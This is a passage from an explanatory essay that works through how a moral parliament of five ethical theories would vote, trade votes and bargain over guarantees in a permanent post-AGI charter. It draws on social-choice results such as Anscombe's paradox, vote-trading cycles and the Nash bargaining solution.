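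| Item | Equal seats | Utilitarian 60 | Kantian 60 | Human-centred 60 | Suffering-focused 60 | Egalitarian 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| Material minimum | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Power limit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Liberty | 60 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Suffering ban | 80 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Digital standing | 60 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
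| Expansion share | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Human rule | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 10 |

Only the material minimum and the power limit pass in all six cases. Survival and the suffering ban each fail once, when the one theory that opposes them has 60 seats. Digital standing, which fails at baseline, passes when the theories have equal seats.

A theory with 60 seats wins all eight votes, however strongly the other 40 delegates object. The imaginary lottery that Newberry and Ord use to protect minorities has no effect here, because with two options and no bargaining, a delegate's best vote is the same whether a lottery or a majority decides the outcome.

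### Drawing the credences at random

Six hand-picked cases are arguably weak evidence. One alternative is to treat every possible way of dividing 100 per cent among the five theories as equally likely and calculate how often each item passes.

The pass rates can be calculated without simulation. Drawing the five credences at random is like breaking a metre-long stick at four random points and giving each theory one piece. The first piece is longer than half a metre only if all four breaks fall in the far half of the stick, which has a probability of (½)⁴, or 1 in 16. Every other piece has the same chance of being that long. The expansion share and human rule each need one particular theory to have more than half the credence, so each passes in 6.25 per cent of draws. Survival and the suffering ban each fail only if one particular theory has more than half, so each passes in 93.75 per cent.

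Liberty and digital standing depend on two theories together. The first two pieces end at the second break, so they come to less than half a metre if at least two of the four breaks fall in the near half. The chance that no break falls there is 1 in 16, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 in 16. That leaves 11 in 16, or 68.75 per cent. (In statistical terms, a single credence follows a Beta(1,4) distribution, and the sum of two follows a Beta(2,3).)

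In half of these draws, the first six items pass and the last two fail. One draw in eight produces the baseline charter, which has only the first five items. In 5 out of 16 draws (about 31 per cent), a single theory has more than half the seats and decides every vote.

Each pass rate is the share of an imaginary population of drafters, spread evenly over every possible opinion, whose parliaments would pass the guarantee. Liberty's 69 per cent is therefore not the probability that liberty deserves to be permanent. The even spread is an assumption, and it affects the results.

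The pass rates depend partly on how the drafter counts theories. The Kantians and egalitarians give every item a score of the same sign, so they always vote the same way when items are voted on separately. Newberry and Ord see an advantage in the parliament treating 90 delegates the same whether they belong to one kind of utilitarianism or to ten kinds that agree. That holds for a single vote with fixed seats, but not for the random draw. There, merging the Kantians and egalitarians leaves four pieces of stick instead of five, and the pass rate for liberty falls from 68.75 per cent to 50. If the drafter instead split utilitarianism into two versions that voted alike, the expansion share would pass in 18.75 per cent of draws, three times as often as with the original five theories.

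An even spread also gives the same weight to a drafter who is 95 per cent sure of egalitarianism as to one who is undecided. A more realistic draw would cluster around some considered opinion. One way to do this is to break the stick at 19 random points and give the utilitarians six of the 20 pieces, the Kantians and human-centred delegates five each, and the other two theories two each. Each theory then gets its baseline credence on average, but individual draws vary a good deal.

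| Item | Pass rate, all splits equally likely | Kantians and egalitarians merged | Draws clustered around the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 93.75% | 87.5% | over 99.9% |
| Material minimum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Power limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liberty | 68.75% | 50% | 82% |
| Suffering ban | 93.75% | 87.5% | 99% |
| Digital standing | 68.75% | 50% | 32% |
| Expansion share | 6.25% | 12.5% | 3.2% |
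| Human rule | 6.25% | 12.5% | 1.0% |

Liberty and digital standing pass equally often in the even draw, but in the clustered draw one passes more than twice as often as the other. This difference comes from the credences, so anyone arguing about digital standing has to argue about where the credences come from.

### Where the credences could come from

The obvious source of credences is the drafter's own judgement. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users set these themselves. But most people have never tried to say whether they are 20 or 35 per cent sure of Kantian ethics. A funding proposal for the same software, Manifund's *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*, says that some users may not know how to specify their credences and suggests a short quiz.

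A drafter could also consult expert opinion. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports the answers of 1,785 philosophers to a 2020 survey. Asked about normative ethics, 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, which includes Kant's theory, 31 per cent towards consequentialism and 37 per cent towards virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. The figures add up to 100 partly by chance, because respondents could choose more than one answer.

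If a drafter uses these figures as seats, treating the deontologists as Kantians and the consequentialists as total utilitarians, then survival, the material minimum, the power limit and the suffering ban pass because both groups support them. Human rule fails because both oppose it. On liberty, digital standing and the expansion share, the two groups split 32 to 31, so the 37 virtue ethicists decide. The worked example has no seats for virtue ethics, and it is hard to guess how a virtue ethicist would vote on a share of the galaxies.

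The survey fits the parliament badly in other ways. Many consequentialists are not total utilitarians and would not want as many happy lives as possible. Suffering-focused ethics was not among the options. Egalitarianism got 44 per cent, but in a separate question about political philosophy, so the figure cannot go on the same scale as the others. In that question, 13 per cent leaned towards libertarianism. The material minimum passes at every possible credence partly because the parliament leaves out libertarians who think that taxing people to feed others violates their rights, and who would vote against it. With 13 seats for libertarians, it would still pass comfortably, but not at every possible credence.

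In the same survey, 39 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected or leaned against it. This is a question of fact, so the answers bear on the delegates' scores for digital standing, not on the number of seats.

Even a perfect survey of philosophers would measure how popular each theory is. Popularity is evidence of truth only to the extent that philosophers tend to get closer to the truth over time, and nobody has shown that they do. The results also depend on who is surveyed. In the survey *Bioethicists Today*, bioethicists were more likely than the American public to think abortion permissible and less likely to approve of paying organ donors. If a drafter polled the public instead, human-centred common sense might well get more than 50 seats. The charter would then gain permanent human rule and lose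 the suffering ban.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, raise a different worry about credences from surveys. People answer survey questions about generic dilemmas, and their answers may not suit a particular decision. Szabo and Modgil imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either one unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues. With little time and computing power, the robot cannot reliably predict when the blockade will end. Szabo and Modgil would therefore give utilitarianism less credence when judging the insulin option, even if most people are utilitarians.

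If that is right, it applies even more to a permanent charter, whose effects nobody can predict. Suppose the drafter cuts the utilitarians from 30 seats to 15 and divides the freed seats among the other delegations in proportion to their size. Digital standing then passes with about 55 votes. But the cut seems to be a mistake, because poor prediction is another problem that the scores should account for. Utilitarians who cannot tell what a guarantee will do should score it closer to zero, but they keep the same claim to their seats.

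Szabo and Modgil also let credences differ between options, and show that this can lead to choosing an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose two theories both prefer A to B. The first scores them 10 and 9, the second 2 and 1. If the first theory gets 10 per cent credence for A and 90 per cent for B, with the rest going to the second, then A averages 2.8 and B averages 8.2. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The worked example uses the same seats for all eight items, because even one set of seats will be hard for a drafter to defend.

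### Requiring two thirds

Since nobody can be sure how many seats each moral view should get, a drafter might require a wider margin before making any guarantee permanent. Under a two-thirds rule, a guarantee needs 67 votes. With the baseline seats, survival, the material minimum, the power limit and the suffering ban still pass, but liberty fails with 60.

Every item except the two unanimous ones becomes harder to pass. Survival now fails once the suffering-focused delegates hold more than a third of the seats, and the suffering ban fails once the human-centred delegates hold more than a third. The human-centred delegates have 25 seats at baseline, so nine more would block the ban. If all splits are equally likely, survival and the suffering ban each pass in 80 per cent of draws, liberty and digital standing in 41 per cent, and the expansion share and human rule in about 1 per cent.

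The usual argument for simple majority is May's theorem. Goodin and List (2004) explain in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies four appealing conditions. One condition is that the rule treats both options alike, which a two-thirds rule violates by deliberately favouring no guarantee. This bias has some justification in a charter, since people can add a missing guarantee later but cannot remove a permanent one, and credences may shift after the vote.

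The reason is weaker for liberty, because leaving it out of the charter could also be permanent if AGI lets a government abolish freedom of conscience for good. A drafter might therefore treat a narrow result as undecided. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* describes a rule under which two options count as tied unless a large enough proportion of voters prefers one. With a two-thirds threshold, the parliament would reject the expansion share (70 against) and human rule (75 against), and would leave liberty and digital standing tied. The drafter would then know which items were close, but would need another way to break the ties.

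### Whether a majority can lose most of the votes

Voting item by item can leave a majority of voters on the losing side of most votes, a defect the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. Plus, a popular mathematics magazine, illustrates it with five people deciding whether to decorate the house, tidy the garden and buy a television. Ali, Bob and Carla each want two of the three, and each says no to a different one. The other two people say no to everything. Every proposal then loses by three votes to two, so three of the five people have each lost two votes out of three. Given a choice between "yes to everything" and "no to everything", those three would choose yes.

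If this happened to a charter, most delegates would be unhappy with a document that majorities had approved line by line. How often it happens among voters in general depends on how one models them, and Mbih and Valeu (2016) calculate its frequency under two models of random voting.

*Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* (Wagner 1983) shows that the paradox cannot occur if the winning sides average at least 75 per cent of the vote. At baseline the winning sides, including those that reject an item, have 90, 100, 100, 60, 75, 55, 70 and 75 per cent. They average 78.1 per cent, so the paradox cannot occur at baseline. Without the two unanimous items, the average would be 70.8 per cent, too low for the rule to exclude the paradox.

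The Kantians and egalitarians get the result they voted for on seven of the eight items, the utilitarians and human-centred delegates on six, and the suffering-focused delegates on five. Other credences can't produce the paradox with these scores either. If one theory has more than half the seats, its delegates win every vote, so a majority of the parliament gets every result it voted for. If no theory has more than half, each theory's delegates still get the result they voted for on at least four of the eight items.

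Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, discuss a stricter test of whether any other package would beat the item-by-item result in a direct vote. They prove that this is computationally hard to check in general, but with eight items there are only 255 rival charters to check. The baseline charter beats all of them if delegates prefer whichever charter agrees with them on more items.

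Even so, the winning charter is nobody's first choice. The Kantians and egalitarians come closest, but they also wanted digital standing. This result is a mild relative of the voting paradoxes that Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker describe, in which voting on items separately gives a different outcome from voting on whole packages.

Counting wins also treats all eight items as equally important, which no delegate believes. The utilitarians lose on liberty, which is worth one point to them, and on the expansion share, which is worth ten. One of their six wins, the defeat of digital standing, is also worth only one point. They would give it up for the expansion share, but separate votes don't let them offer the exchange.

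## Vote trading between delegates

In vote trading, delegates vote against their own view on an item they care little about, in return for votes on another they care about more. Legislators do this routinely, and Americans call it logrolling. In the worked example, the utilitarians' obvious partners are the Kantians, who want digital standing and only slightly dislike the expansion share.

Vote trading between delegates is one case of moral trade, which Ord (2015) defines in *Moral Trade* as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he enjoys many vegetarian dishes. He agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to poverty charities.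 Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the world is better for it.

According to Ord, the best-known practical cases involve votes. A small party that holds the balance of power will often support several of the government's bills in exchange for one policy it cares about intensely. Voters also traded in the 2000 American presidential election, when websites matched Ralph Nader supporters in closely fought states with Al Gore supporters in safe ones. The Nader supporter voted for Gore, and the Gore supporter for Nader, who needed 5 per cent of the national vote to qualify for federal funding.

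Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers how humanity might reach a future close to the best possible one, assuming that only a narrow range of futures qualifies. It argues that most people probably won't come to agree on the right moral view, and that the most likely route is partial agreement combined with trade or compromise, though only under the right conditions.

### The main deal

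With the baseline seats, digital standing gets 45 votes and the expansion share gets 30, so both fail. Suppose the 30 utilitarians agree to vote for digital standing and the 25 Kantians agree to vote for the expansion share. Digital standing then gets 75 votes, the expansion share gets 55, and both pass.

| Change from the separate-vote result | Utilitarian (30) | Kantian (25) | Human-centred (25) | Suffering-focused (10) | Egalitarian (10) |
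|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital standing passes | −1 | +6 | −7 | +4 | +5 |
| Expansion share passes | +10 | −1 | −2 | −10 | −3 |
| Both pass | +9 | +5 | −9 | −6 | +2 |

The deal is possible because each bloc has enough votes to decide the item the other wants. Digital standing needs six more votes and the expansion share needs 21, so neither bloc has to deliver all its votes. The egalitarians gain two points without giving anything up. The human-centred and suffering-focused delegates lose from the deal, and neither group has a say in it.

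A Kantian might hesitate to sell a vote at all. Ord thinks theories of duty leave plenty of room for moral trade, as long as nobody has to do what they consider forbidden. Setting aside galaxies that nobody owns probably meets that condition. But a Kantian who thought the expansion share treated future people as mere means to a larger total would refuse the trade, and a score of −1 would misrepresent that view.

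Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Utilitarians are risky partners because, as Ord notes, most forms of consequentialism would tell a person to break a deal if nothing enforced it and her reputation would not suffer. Once the Kantians had voted for the expansion share, the utilitarians could gain a point by breaking their promise and voting against digital standing. The parliament can prevent this by voting on digital standing first, so that the utilitarians have to keep their side of the deal before the Kantians do. The Kantians, who would vote second, think it wrong to break a promise.

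The parties also need what Ord calls counterfactual trust, or confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing without a deal. If the utilitarians scored digital standing at +1 instead of −1, it would pass without a deal, and the Kantians would have no reason to offer anything in return. A utilitarian delegate who privately held the +1 view but claimed to hold the −1 view would end up with +11 instead of +1. The drafter assigns the scores, so no delegate can lie in this way. But a drafter with utilitarian sympathies should double-check the −1, since it lets the utilitarians gain a concession for their vote.

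### Why human rule cannot get in by trading

At baseline, the main deal is the only bargain that benefits every participating bloc, apart from versions of it that add pointless concessions. So the human-centred delegates cannot use vote trading to win permanent human rule, the item they most want to add.

Human rule has 25 votes and needs at least 26 more. The suffering-focused and egalitarian delegates have only 20 between them, so either the Kantians or the utilitarians would have to vote for it too. The Kantians would lose 8 points under human rule, and the only thing they want and don't already have is digital standing, worth 6 points, so no offer can make up their loss.

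The utilitarians come much closer to a trade. They lose 10 points if human rule passes and gain 10 if the expansion share passes, so a charter with both leaves them no better or worse off. The human-centred delegates would gladly make that exchange, since they would gain 9 points and lose 2. To tempt the utilitarians, they could also help to vote down liberty, which would gain the utilitarians one point. But the human-centred delegates value liberty at 8, so they would then lose a point overall.

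This result depends on a single point in an invented score. If the utilitarians scored human rule at −9, both blocs would gain from the exchange. If they scored it at −4, as a milder utilitarian might, they would gain 6 points. They would still prefer the main deal, which gives them 9, but the human-centred delegates would be a serious alternative partner.

### When the utilitarians have nothing to sell

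If each theory has 20 seats, digital standing passes with 60 votes without any trades. The expansion share has 20 votes, and Kantian support would raise it only to 40. The utilitarians could not change the result on any of the eight items by switching their votes. The Kantians and egalitarians already have exactly the charter they want, so no bargain could improve it for them.

The deal is also fragile close to the baseline. It is available when three conditions hold:

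- The utilitarians and human-centred delegates together have at least 50 seats, so that digital standing fails without a deal.
- The utilitarians and Kantians together have more than 50 seats, so that their votes can carry the expansion share.
- The utilitarians have no more than 50 seats, since otherwise they can pass the expansion share alone.

At baseline, the first two totals are both 55. Moving five seats from the utilitarians to the egalitarians would prevent the deal, because the utilitarians and Kantians would then have exactly 50. If every division of credence among the five theories is equally likely, all three conditions hold in one draw out of 16. The deal would therefore raise the expansion share's pass rate from 6.25 to 12.5 per cent and digital standing's from 68.75 to 75 per cent.

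A drafter who includes the expansion share because of the main deal is therefore relying on fairly precise credences as well as the scores.

### A majority for every alternative

The main deal can also fail after the delegates have made it. Suppose that the first five items are certain to be in the charter and human rule is excluded. That leaves four possible charters, which contain digital standing, the expansion share, both, or neither. If delegates compare whole charters by adding up their scores, three of the head-to-head votes go as follows.

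| Winner | Loser | Votes | Who prefers the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items | Neither | 65 to 35 | Utilitarians, Kantians, egalitarians |
| Expansion share alone | Both items | 55 to 45 | Utilitarians, human-centred |
| Neither | Expansion share alone | 70 to 30 | Everyone except the utilitarians |

Each of these results comes from a believable offer. After the main deal, the human-centred delegates stand to lose 9 points. They can offer the utilitarians their 25 votes for the expansion share if the utilitarians go back to opposing digital standing. The utilitarians would then get 10 points instead of 9, and the human-centred delegates would lose 2 instead of 9. But with digital standing defeated, the human-centred delegates, like everyone except the utilitarians, would rather not have the expansion share. The utilitarians then have good reason to go back to the Kantians.

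The human-centred delegates can also defend themselves by voting for digital standing. Six of their votes would be enough to pass it. They would lose 7 points instead of 9, and the Kantians, who would no longer need the utilitarians, would get 6 points instead of 5. Digital standing alone beats the main deal by 70 votes to 30 but loses to a charter with neither item by 55 to 45, which returns the delegates to where they started.

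A theorem in Kadane's *On division of the question* (1972) explains the pattern. If one package beats every other package in head-to-head majority votes, it must be the package that separate votes produce. R. E. Park had published much the same result in 1967, but it received little notice.

The proof is short. Any other charter goes against the majority on at least one item. Change that one item so that the majority gets its way, and leave everything else alone. Everyone in that majority prefers the new charter, so the old one loses to it. No charter except the separate-vote result can escape this argument. In the worked example, the separate-vote result loses to the main deal by 65 to 35, so all 256 possible charters lose to some rival. (It did beat every rival when delegates merely counted the items on which they agreed with a charter, but that count ignores how much each item matters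 to them.)

Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, went further and argued that the preferences that make vote trading possible are the same ones that produce cycles. More recent work suggests this can't be true of every kind of trade. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, construct a committee of five with three proposals in which one package beats all the others. Pairs of members can still profit by trading, and a sequence of such trades ends at a different package, which a majority likes less than the first.

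### Whether the trading ever stops

Bargaining can end even when majorities cycle. In Casella and Palfrey's model, votes are like paper ballots, each marked with the proposal it applies to. Ballots can be traded, and whoever holds a ballot casts it. People trade only if everyone involved would be better off if the vote were held immediately afterwards.

Earlier writers had feared that vote trading would repeat endlessly unless somebody restricted it. Casella and Palfrey prove that, from any starting point, some sequence of trades reaches a stable position, in which no group can gain by trading again. If people trade only in pairs and never swap ballots that make no difference, every sequence ends. The proof scores each voter by multiplying the number of ballots they hold on each proposal by how much they care about it, then adding the results. When every proposal is one vote from the opposite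 result, a profitable trade of this kind always raises both traders' scores. The scores cannot rise forever because the number of ballots is finite.

They also show that with just two proposals, trading ends at either the separate-vote result or its exact reverse, whichever more voters prefer. If the charter's other six items are settled, trading ends at the main deal, because 65 delegates prefer both items to neither. Their committees have an odd number of voters to rule out ties, but no tie arises here.

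The human-centred delegates can no longer break up the deal because the utilitarians have handed over their 30 ballots on digital standing and cannot go back to voting against it. The Kantians hold 55 ballots on that item, and the human-centred delegates would have to trade for at least 25 of the 75 in favour to defeat it. Their offer to support the expansion share is no use to the utilitarians, who already control 55 ballots on it.

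Two guarantees, digital standing and the expansion share, therefore depend on whether delegates can take back a promise, which Newberry and Ord do not specify. If promises bind, the charter contains both. If delegates can always reconsider, neither is settled, and the result depends on when the drafter stops the debate. Binding promises seem the more sensible assumption for imaginary delegates, but this procedural assumption gives the utilitarians nine points.

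### The cost to bystanders

Economists in the 1960s argued that trading votes should make everyone better off, much as trading goods does, because it lets people use their influence on what matters most to them. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, replied that vote trades also affect people who take no part in them. In the main deal, for example, the human-centred delegates lose 9 points and the suffering-focused delegates lose 6, though neither group takes part in it.

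Riker and Brams's paradox is that vote trades that each benefit the traders can together leave everyone worse off. In an invented example, Dana, Eli and Fay are voting on six bills. Eli and Fay outvote Dana on the first bill, and Dana and Fay outvote Eli on the second. On each bill, the outvoted delegate would gain 3 points if the result were reversed, and the other two would lose 2 each.

Dana and Eli trade votes on two bills. Dana gains 3 points on the first bill and loses 2 on the second, Eli does the opposite, and each ends up 1 point better off. Fay, who was on the winning side of both bills before the trade, loses 4 points. Eli and Fay can make the same sort of trade on the third and fourth bills at Dana's expense, and Fay and Dana can do so on the fifth and sixth at Eli's. After all three trades, each person has gained 1 point twice and lost 4 points once, which leaves them 2 points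 worse off than if nobody had traded. Refusing to trade doesn't help, since Fay, for example, would still lose 4 points from Dana and Eli's trade.

Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably beneficial to society but that systematic trading may produce the paradox. At baseline, the charter falls in the first category, because it offers only one worthwhile trade and three of the five theories gain from it. A longer charter would offer more trades, so a drafter who keeps adding items should check whether any theory still does better than it would have without trading.

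The paradox also requires that people can trade only in pairs. If Dana, Eli and Fay could all negotiate together, they would agree to cancel the three trades. More generally, Casella and Palfrey prove that when groups of any size can trade, including the whole committee, trading cannot end at a result that everybody likes less than some other available result. Because a moral parliament is imaginary, a modeller can simply allow groups of any size to trade.

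The delegates also know each other's scores, which helps them. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) studies committees whose members have to offer trades to an anonymous partner without knowing what that partner wants. In this model, such trades usually lower the group's welfare, though there are exceptions. Letting members buy votes with money would not necessarily help. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) analyses a market in which people buy and sell votes on a single issue. In the equilibrium it describes, if any trade happens, one person ends up with enough votes to dictate the result, and the group does worse than under simple majority voting.

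### Vote trading in the laboratory

The delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so their trades can't be observed, but real people do trade votes in experiments. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2017) reports an experiment with 85 Columbia University students, held over six sessions in November 2014. Students voted by computer on two or three issues in committees of five, and everyone could see how many points each member would earn from each result. They had two or three minutes to post offers such as "my vote on A for your vote on B", and each completed trade added ten seconds. The computer then cast each vote the way its holder preferred. Students earned $36 on average, including a $10 show-up fee.

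In the version with two issues, the theory predicted exactly two trades. Before any trades, A would fail and B would pass. One pair of voters could gain by reversing both results, and a different pair could then gain by reversing them back. The committee would end up with its original result, but the votes would be distributed differently among its members.

The students made at least one trade in 96 per cent of groups, and the average was between two and three trades per round. Trading ended in a stable position in 76 per cent of rounds with two issues and 64 per cent of rounds with three. More than 80 per cent of rounds ended at most one trade away from stability. The students tended to end up with extra votes on the issues where the theory predicted they would.

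The individual trades fitted the theory less well. Only 17 to 26 per cent immediately benefited both traders, compared with 1 to 3 per cent if people had traded at random. More than 40 per cent changed nothing for either party. Many students seem to have collected votes on the issues they cared about most, even where their side was already winning, perhaps as insurance against later trades. Extra votes on the winning side make a result harder to reverse, which may be why the most common final result in every version was the one that would have happened without trading.

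If delegates behaved like these students, the charter would probably keep its five separate-vote items and leave out the other three. There are two reasons not to rely on this prediction. A moral parliament is supposed to represent what competent advocates would agree on, rather than what students can agree on in three minutes. Casella and Palfrey also designed every version of their experiment so that the package that would have won without trading beat every other package. The charter has no such package, so trading might be less likely to lead back to the outcome without trading.

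### Bargaining as if a lottery decided

Under honest majority voting, a theory has nothing to bargain with when its votes aren't pivotal. Proportional chances voting, the lottery method that Newberry and Ord prefer, addresses this problem because every vote has some value and even a large majority has a reason to negotiate.

Using an actual lottery to decide a permanent charter would be alarming. At baseline, permanent human rule would have a 25 per cent chance of passing, and the guarantee of survival would have a 10 per cent chance of failing. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins.

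With 20 seats each, the main deal now looks worthwhile to both sides. Twenty extra votes raise an item's supposed chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The Kantians therefore expect to gain 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 on digital standing and lose 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 by supporting the expansion share. The utilitarians expect to gain 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 on the expansion share and lose 0.2 on digital standing. After the blocs make the deal, digital standing passes with 80 votes instead of 60, but the expansion share fails with 40, so the utilitarians get nothing in return for their votes.

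The utilitarians can also trade with the egalitarians. The utilitarians score liberty at −1 and the egalitarians score it at +3. If the 20 utilitarians vote for liberty, the egalitarians think they gain 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points. In return, 15 egalitarians can vote for the expansion share, at an apparent loss of 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 points. The expansion share then has 55 votes and passes. But liberty and digital standing would each have passed with 60 votes without any trades, so the Kantians have lost one point and the egalitarians three, and neither group has gained anything.

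Newberry and Ord call the arrangement a deception. The delegates are imaginary, so misleading them wrongs nobody. The more serious worry is that delegates are supposed to serve their theories' aims, and misinformed delegates do this badly. In the case just described, the drafter would make a guarantee permanent partly because the egalitarian delegates had misunderstood the rules.

The device does protect small minorities. Suppose the Kantians have 60 seats and every other theory has ten. With an honest count, the Kantians win every vote and have no reason to negotiate. If they believe in the lottery, ten utilitarian votes for digital standing are worth 0.6 points to them. In exchange, they can give 45 votes to the expansion share, which they expect to lose them 0.45 points. The expansion share then passes with 55 votes. The Kantians actually lose one point, and the utilitarians get the guarantee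 they value at ten. Bostrom hoped the parliament would give small minorities this kind of concession.

But the suffering-focused delegates value stopping the expansion share as highly as the utilitarians value passing it, so they would make offers of their own to the same Kantians. Newberry and Ord don't specify how the bargaining works, so their method doesn't settle which side would win. That may not matter much for a dinner or a donation, but the drafter of a permanent guarantee should at least check whether an item that passes this way would also pass if the delegates knew how the votes would be counted.

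### Buying liberty under a two-thirds rule

A stricter threshold changes what delegates can offer in a trade. If a guarantee needs 67 votes, liberty fails with 60, although its opponents object only slightly. The utilitarians score it at −1 and the suffering-focused delegates at −2, while the Kantians score it at +10 and the human-centred delegates at +8. Either group of opponents could supply enough votes to pass it.

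The utilitarians would ask for the expansion share in return. To reach 67 votes they need both the Kantians and the human-centred delegates, and together the three blocs have 80. Both partners would accept, since they would gain much more from liberty than they would lose from the expansion share. The suffering-focused delegates would lose 12 points, but they can undercut the offer by voting for liberty themselves, which gives it 70 votes.

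| Outcome | Utilitarian | Kantian | Human-centred | Suffering-focused | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty passes with utilitarian votes, and so does the expansion share | +9 | +9 | +6 | −12 | 0 |
| Liberty passes with suffering-focused votes, and the expansion share fails | −1 | +10 | +8 | −2 | +3 |

Every bloc except the utilitarians prefers the second outcome. The utilitarians could offer digital standing to the Kantians and egalitarians in return for votes on the expansion share, but the three blocs have 65 seats, two fewer than they need. The only offer that would tempt the human-centred delegates is support for human rule, and the utilitarians would lose as much by giving it as they would gain from the expansion share.

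Trading puts liberty into the charter under the two-thirds rule, and competition between two small groups of objectors limits what its supporters must concede. But liberty fails if the Kantians and human-centred delegates turn the utilitarians away and the suffering-focused delegates then vote against it after all.

A high voting threshold does not always prevent bad trades. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Uslaner and Davis (1975) extended Riker and Brams's paradox of the same name to committees that decide by unanimity, and found that systematic trading could leave every member worse off there too.

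### Rewriting the expansion share

Newberry and Ord also allow delegates to introduce new options during the negotiation, and a better-worded version of an item may achieve more than any vote trade.

In Ord's essay, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The utilitarians and suffering-focused delegates disagree just as directly about the expansion share, at +10 and −10, but both want the suffering ban.

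The delegates could rewrite the item so that the reserved resources may be used only where somebody enforces the suffering ban. The utilitarians' score might fall from +10 to +9, because enforcement uses resources that could have supported more lives. The suffering-focused delegates' score might rise from −10 to −3, because the ban would prevent much of the misery they fear. If the other scores stay the same, the main deal changes as follows.

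| Main deal | Utilitarian | Kantian | Human-centred | Suffering-focused | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original expansion share | +9 | +5 | −9 | −6 | +2 |
| Rewritten expansion share | +8 | +5 | −9 | +1 | +2 |

Four of the five theories now gain. The suffering-focused delegates still dislike the expansion share, but digital standing is worth 4 points to them, which more than makes up for it.

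Under simple majority, the utilitarians have little reason to accept the new wording. They and the Kantians already have a majority with 55 votes, and they would lose a point by accepting it. Under a two-thirds rule, they need the new wording because the original main deal gets at most 65 votes for the expansion share, from the utilitarians, Kantians and egalitarians. With the new wording, the suffering-focused delegates can join, and both items pass with 75 votes.

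Rewriting the deal doesn't remove the cycle. Under simple majority, the new main deal beats a charter with neither item by 75 votes to 25, a larger margin than before. But the expansion share alone still beats the main deal by 55 to 45, because the utilitarians and the human-centred delegates would both rather not have digital standing. A charter with neither item still beats the expansion share alone by 70 to 30. The human-centred delegates also keep their other defence, even under the two-thirds rule, which is to vote for digital standing. It then passes with 70 votes, and the Kantians, suffering-focused delegates and egalitarians all do better than under the rewritten deal.

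## Bargaining over the whole charter, and the problem of threats

Vote trading leaves the charter unsettled, because every possible package loses to some rival. The drafter can avoid this by asking what the five theories would accept if they negotiated over all eight items at once and had to agree unanimously. The mathematician John Nash published a general solution to such bargaining problems in 1950, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt it to moral theories by weighting each theory by credence.

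### The Nash bargaining solution

The calculation needs a disagreement point, the outcome that would follow if the bargaining failed. For each possible charter, the drafter works out how many points each theory gains over the disagreement point, and discards any charter that leaves some theory worse off. The drafter then raises each gain to the power of that theory's credence, multiplies the five results, and chooses the charter with the highest product.

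Suppose first that failure means no charter at all. Every theory scores that outcome at zero, so its gain is its total score for the charter. The first six items, from survival to digital standing, give the following product:

10^0.30 × 36^0.25 × 22^0.25 × 11^0.10 × 34^0.10 ≈ 19.1

The table compares this charter with its two nearest neighbours. None of the 256 possible charters does better than the first six items.

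| Charter | Utilitarian | Kantian | Human-centred | Suffering-focused | Egalitarian | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five items | 11 | 30 | 29 | 7 | 29 | 19.0 |
| First six items | 10 | 36 | 22 | 11 | 34 | 19.1 |
| First seven items | 20 | 35 | 20 | 1 | 31 | 17.8 |

The charter includes digital standing, although only 45 delegates support it and nobody has traded a vote. The formula multiplies gains, so it responds to proportional changes, and a point matters most to whoever has least. Digital standing raises the suffering-focused total from 7 to 11, an increase of more than half, but lowers the human-centred total by only about a quarter. The charter excludes the expansion share because it would leave the suffering-focused delegates with a single point.

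The margin is tiny. The first five items would win if either the human-centred delegates scored digital standing at −8 instead of −7, or two seats moved from the suffering-focused delegates to the human-centred ones.

The method does not require anyone to decide whether ten points to a utilitarian are worth as much as ten points to a Kantian. If the drafter multiplied all the utilitarian scores by ten, the product for every charter would rise by the same factor, 10^0.30, or about two. The three products in the table would become 37.8, 38.2 and 35.5, and the first six items would still win. Nash made this property one of the axioms from which he derived his solution. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, count it as an important advantage, since philosophers disagree about whether comparing scores between theories makes sense. The relative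 sizes of the scores within each theory still matter, so the doubts about the Kantian column remain.

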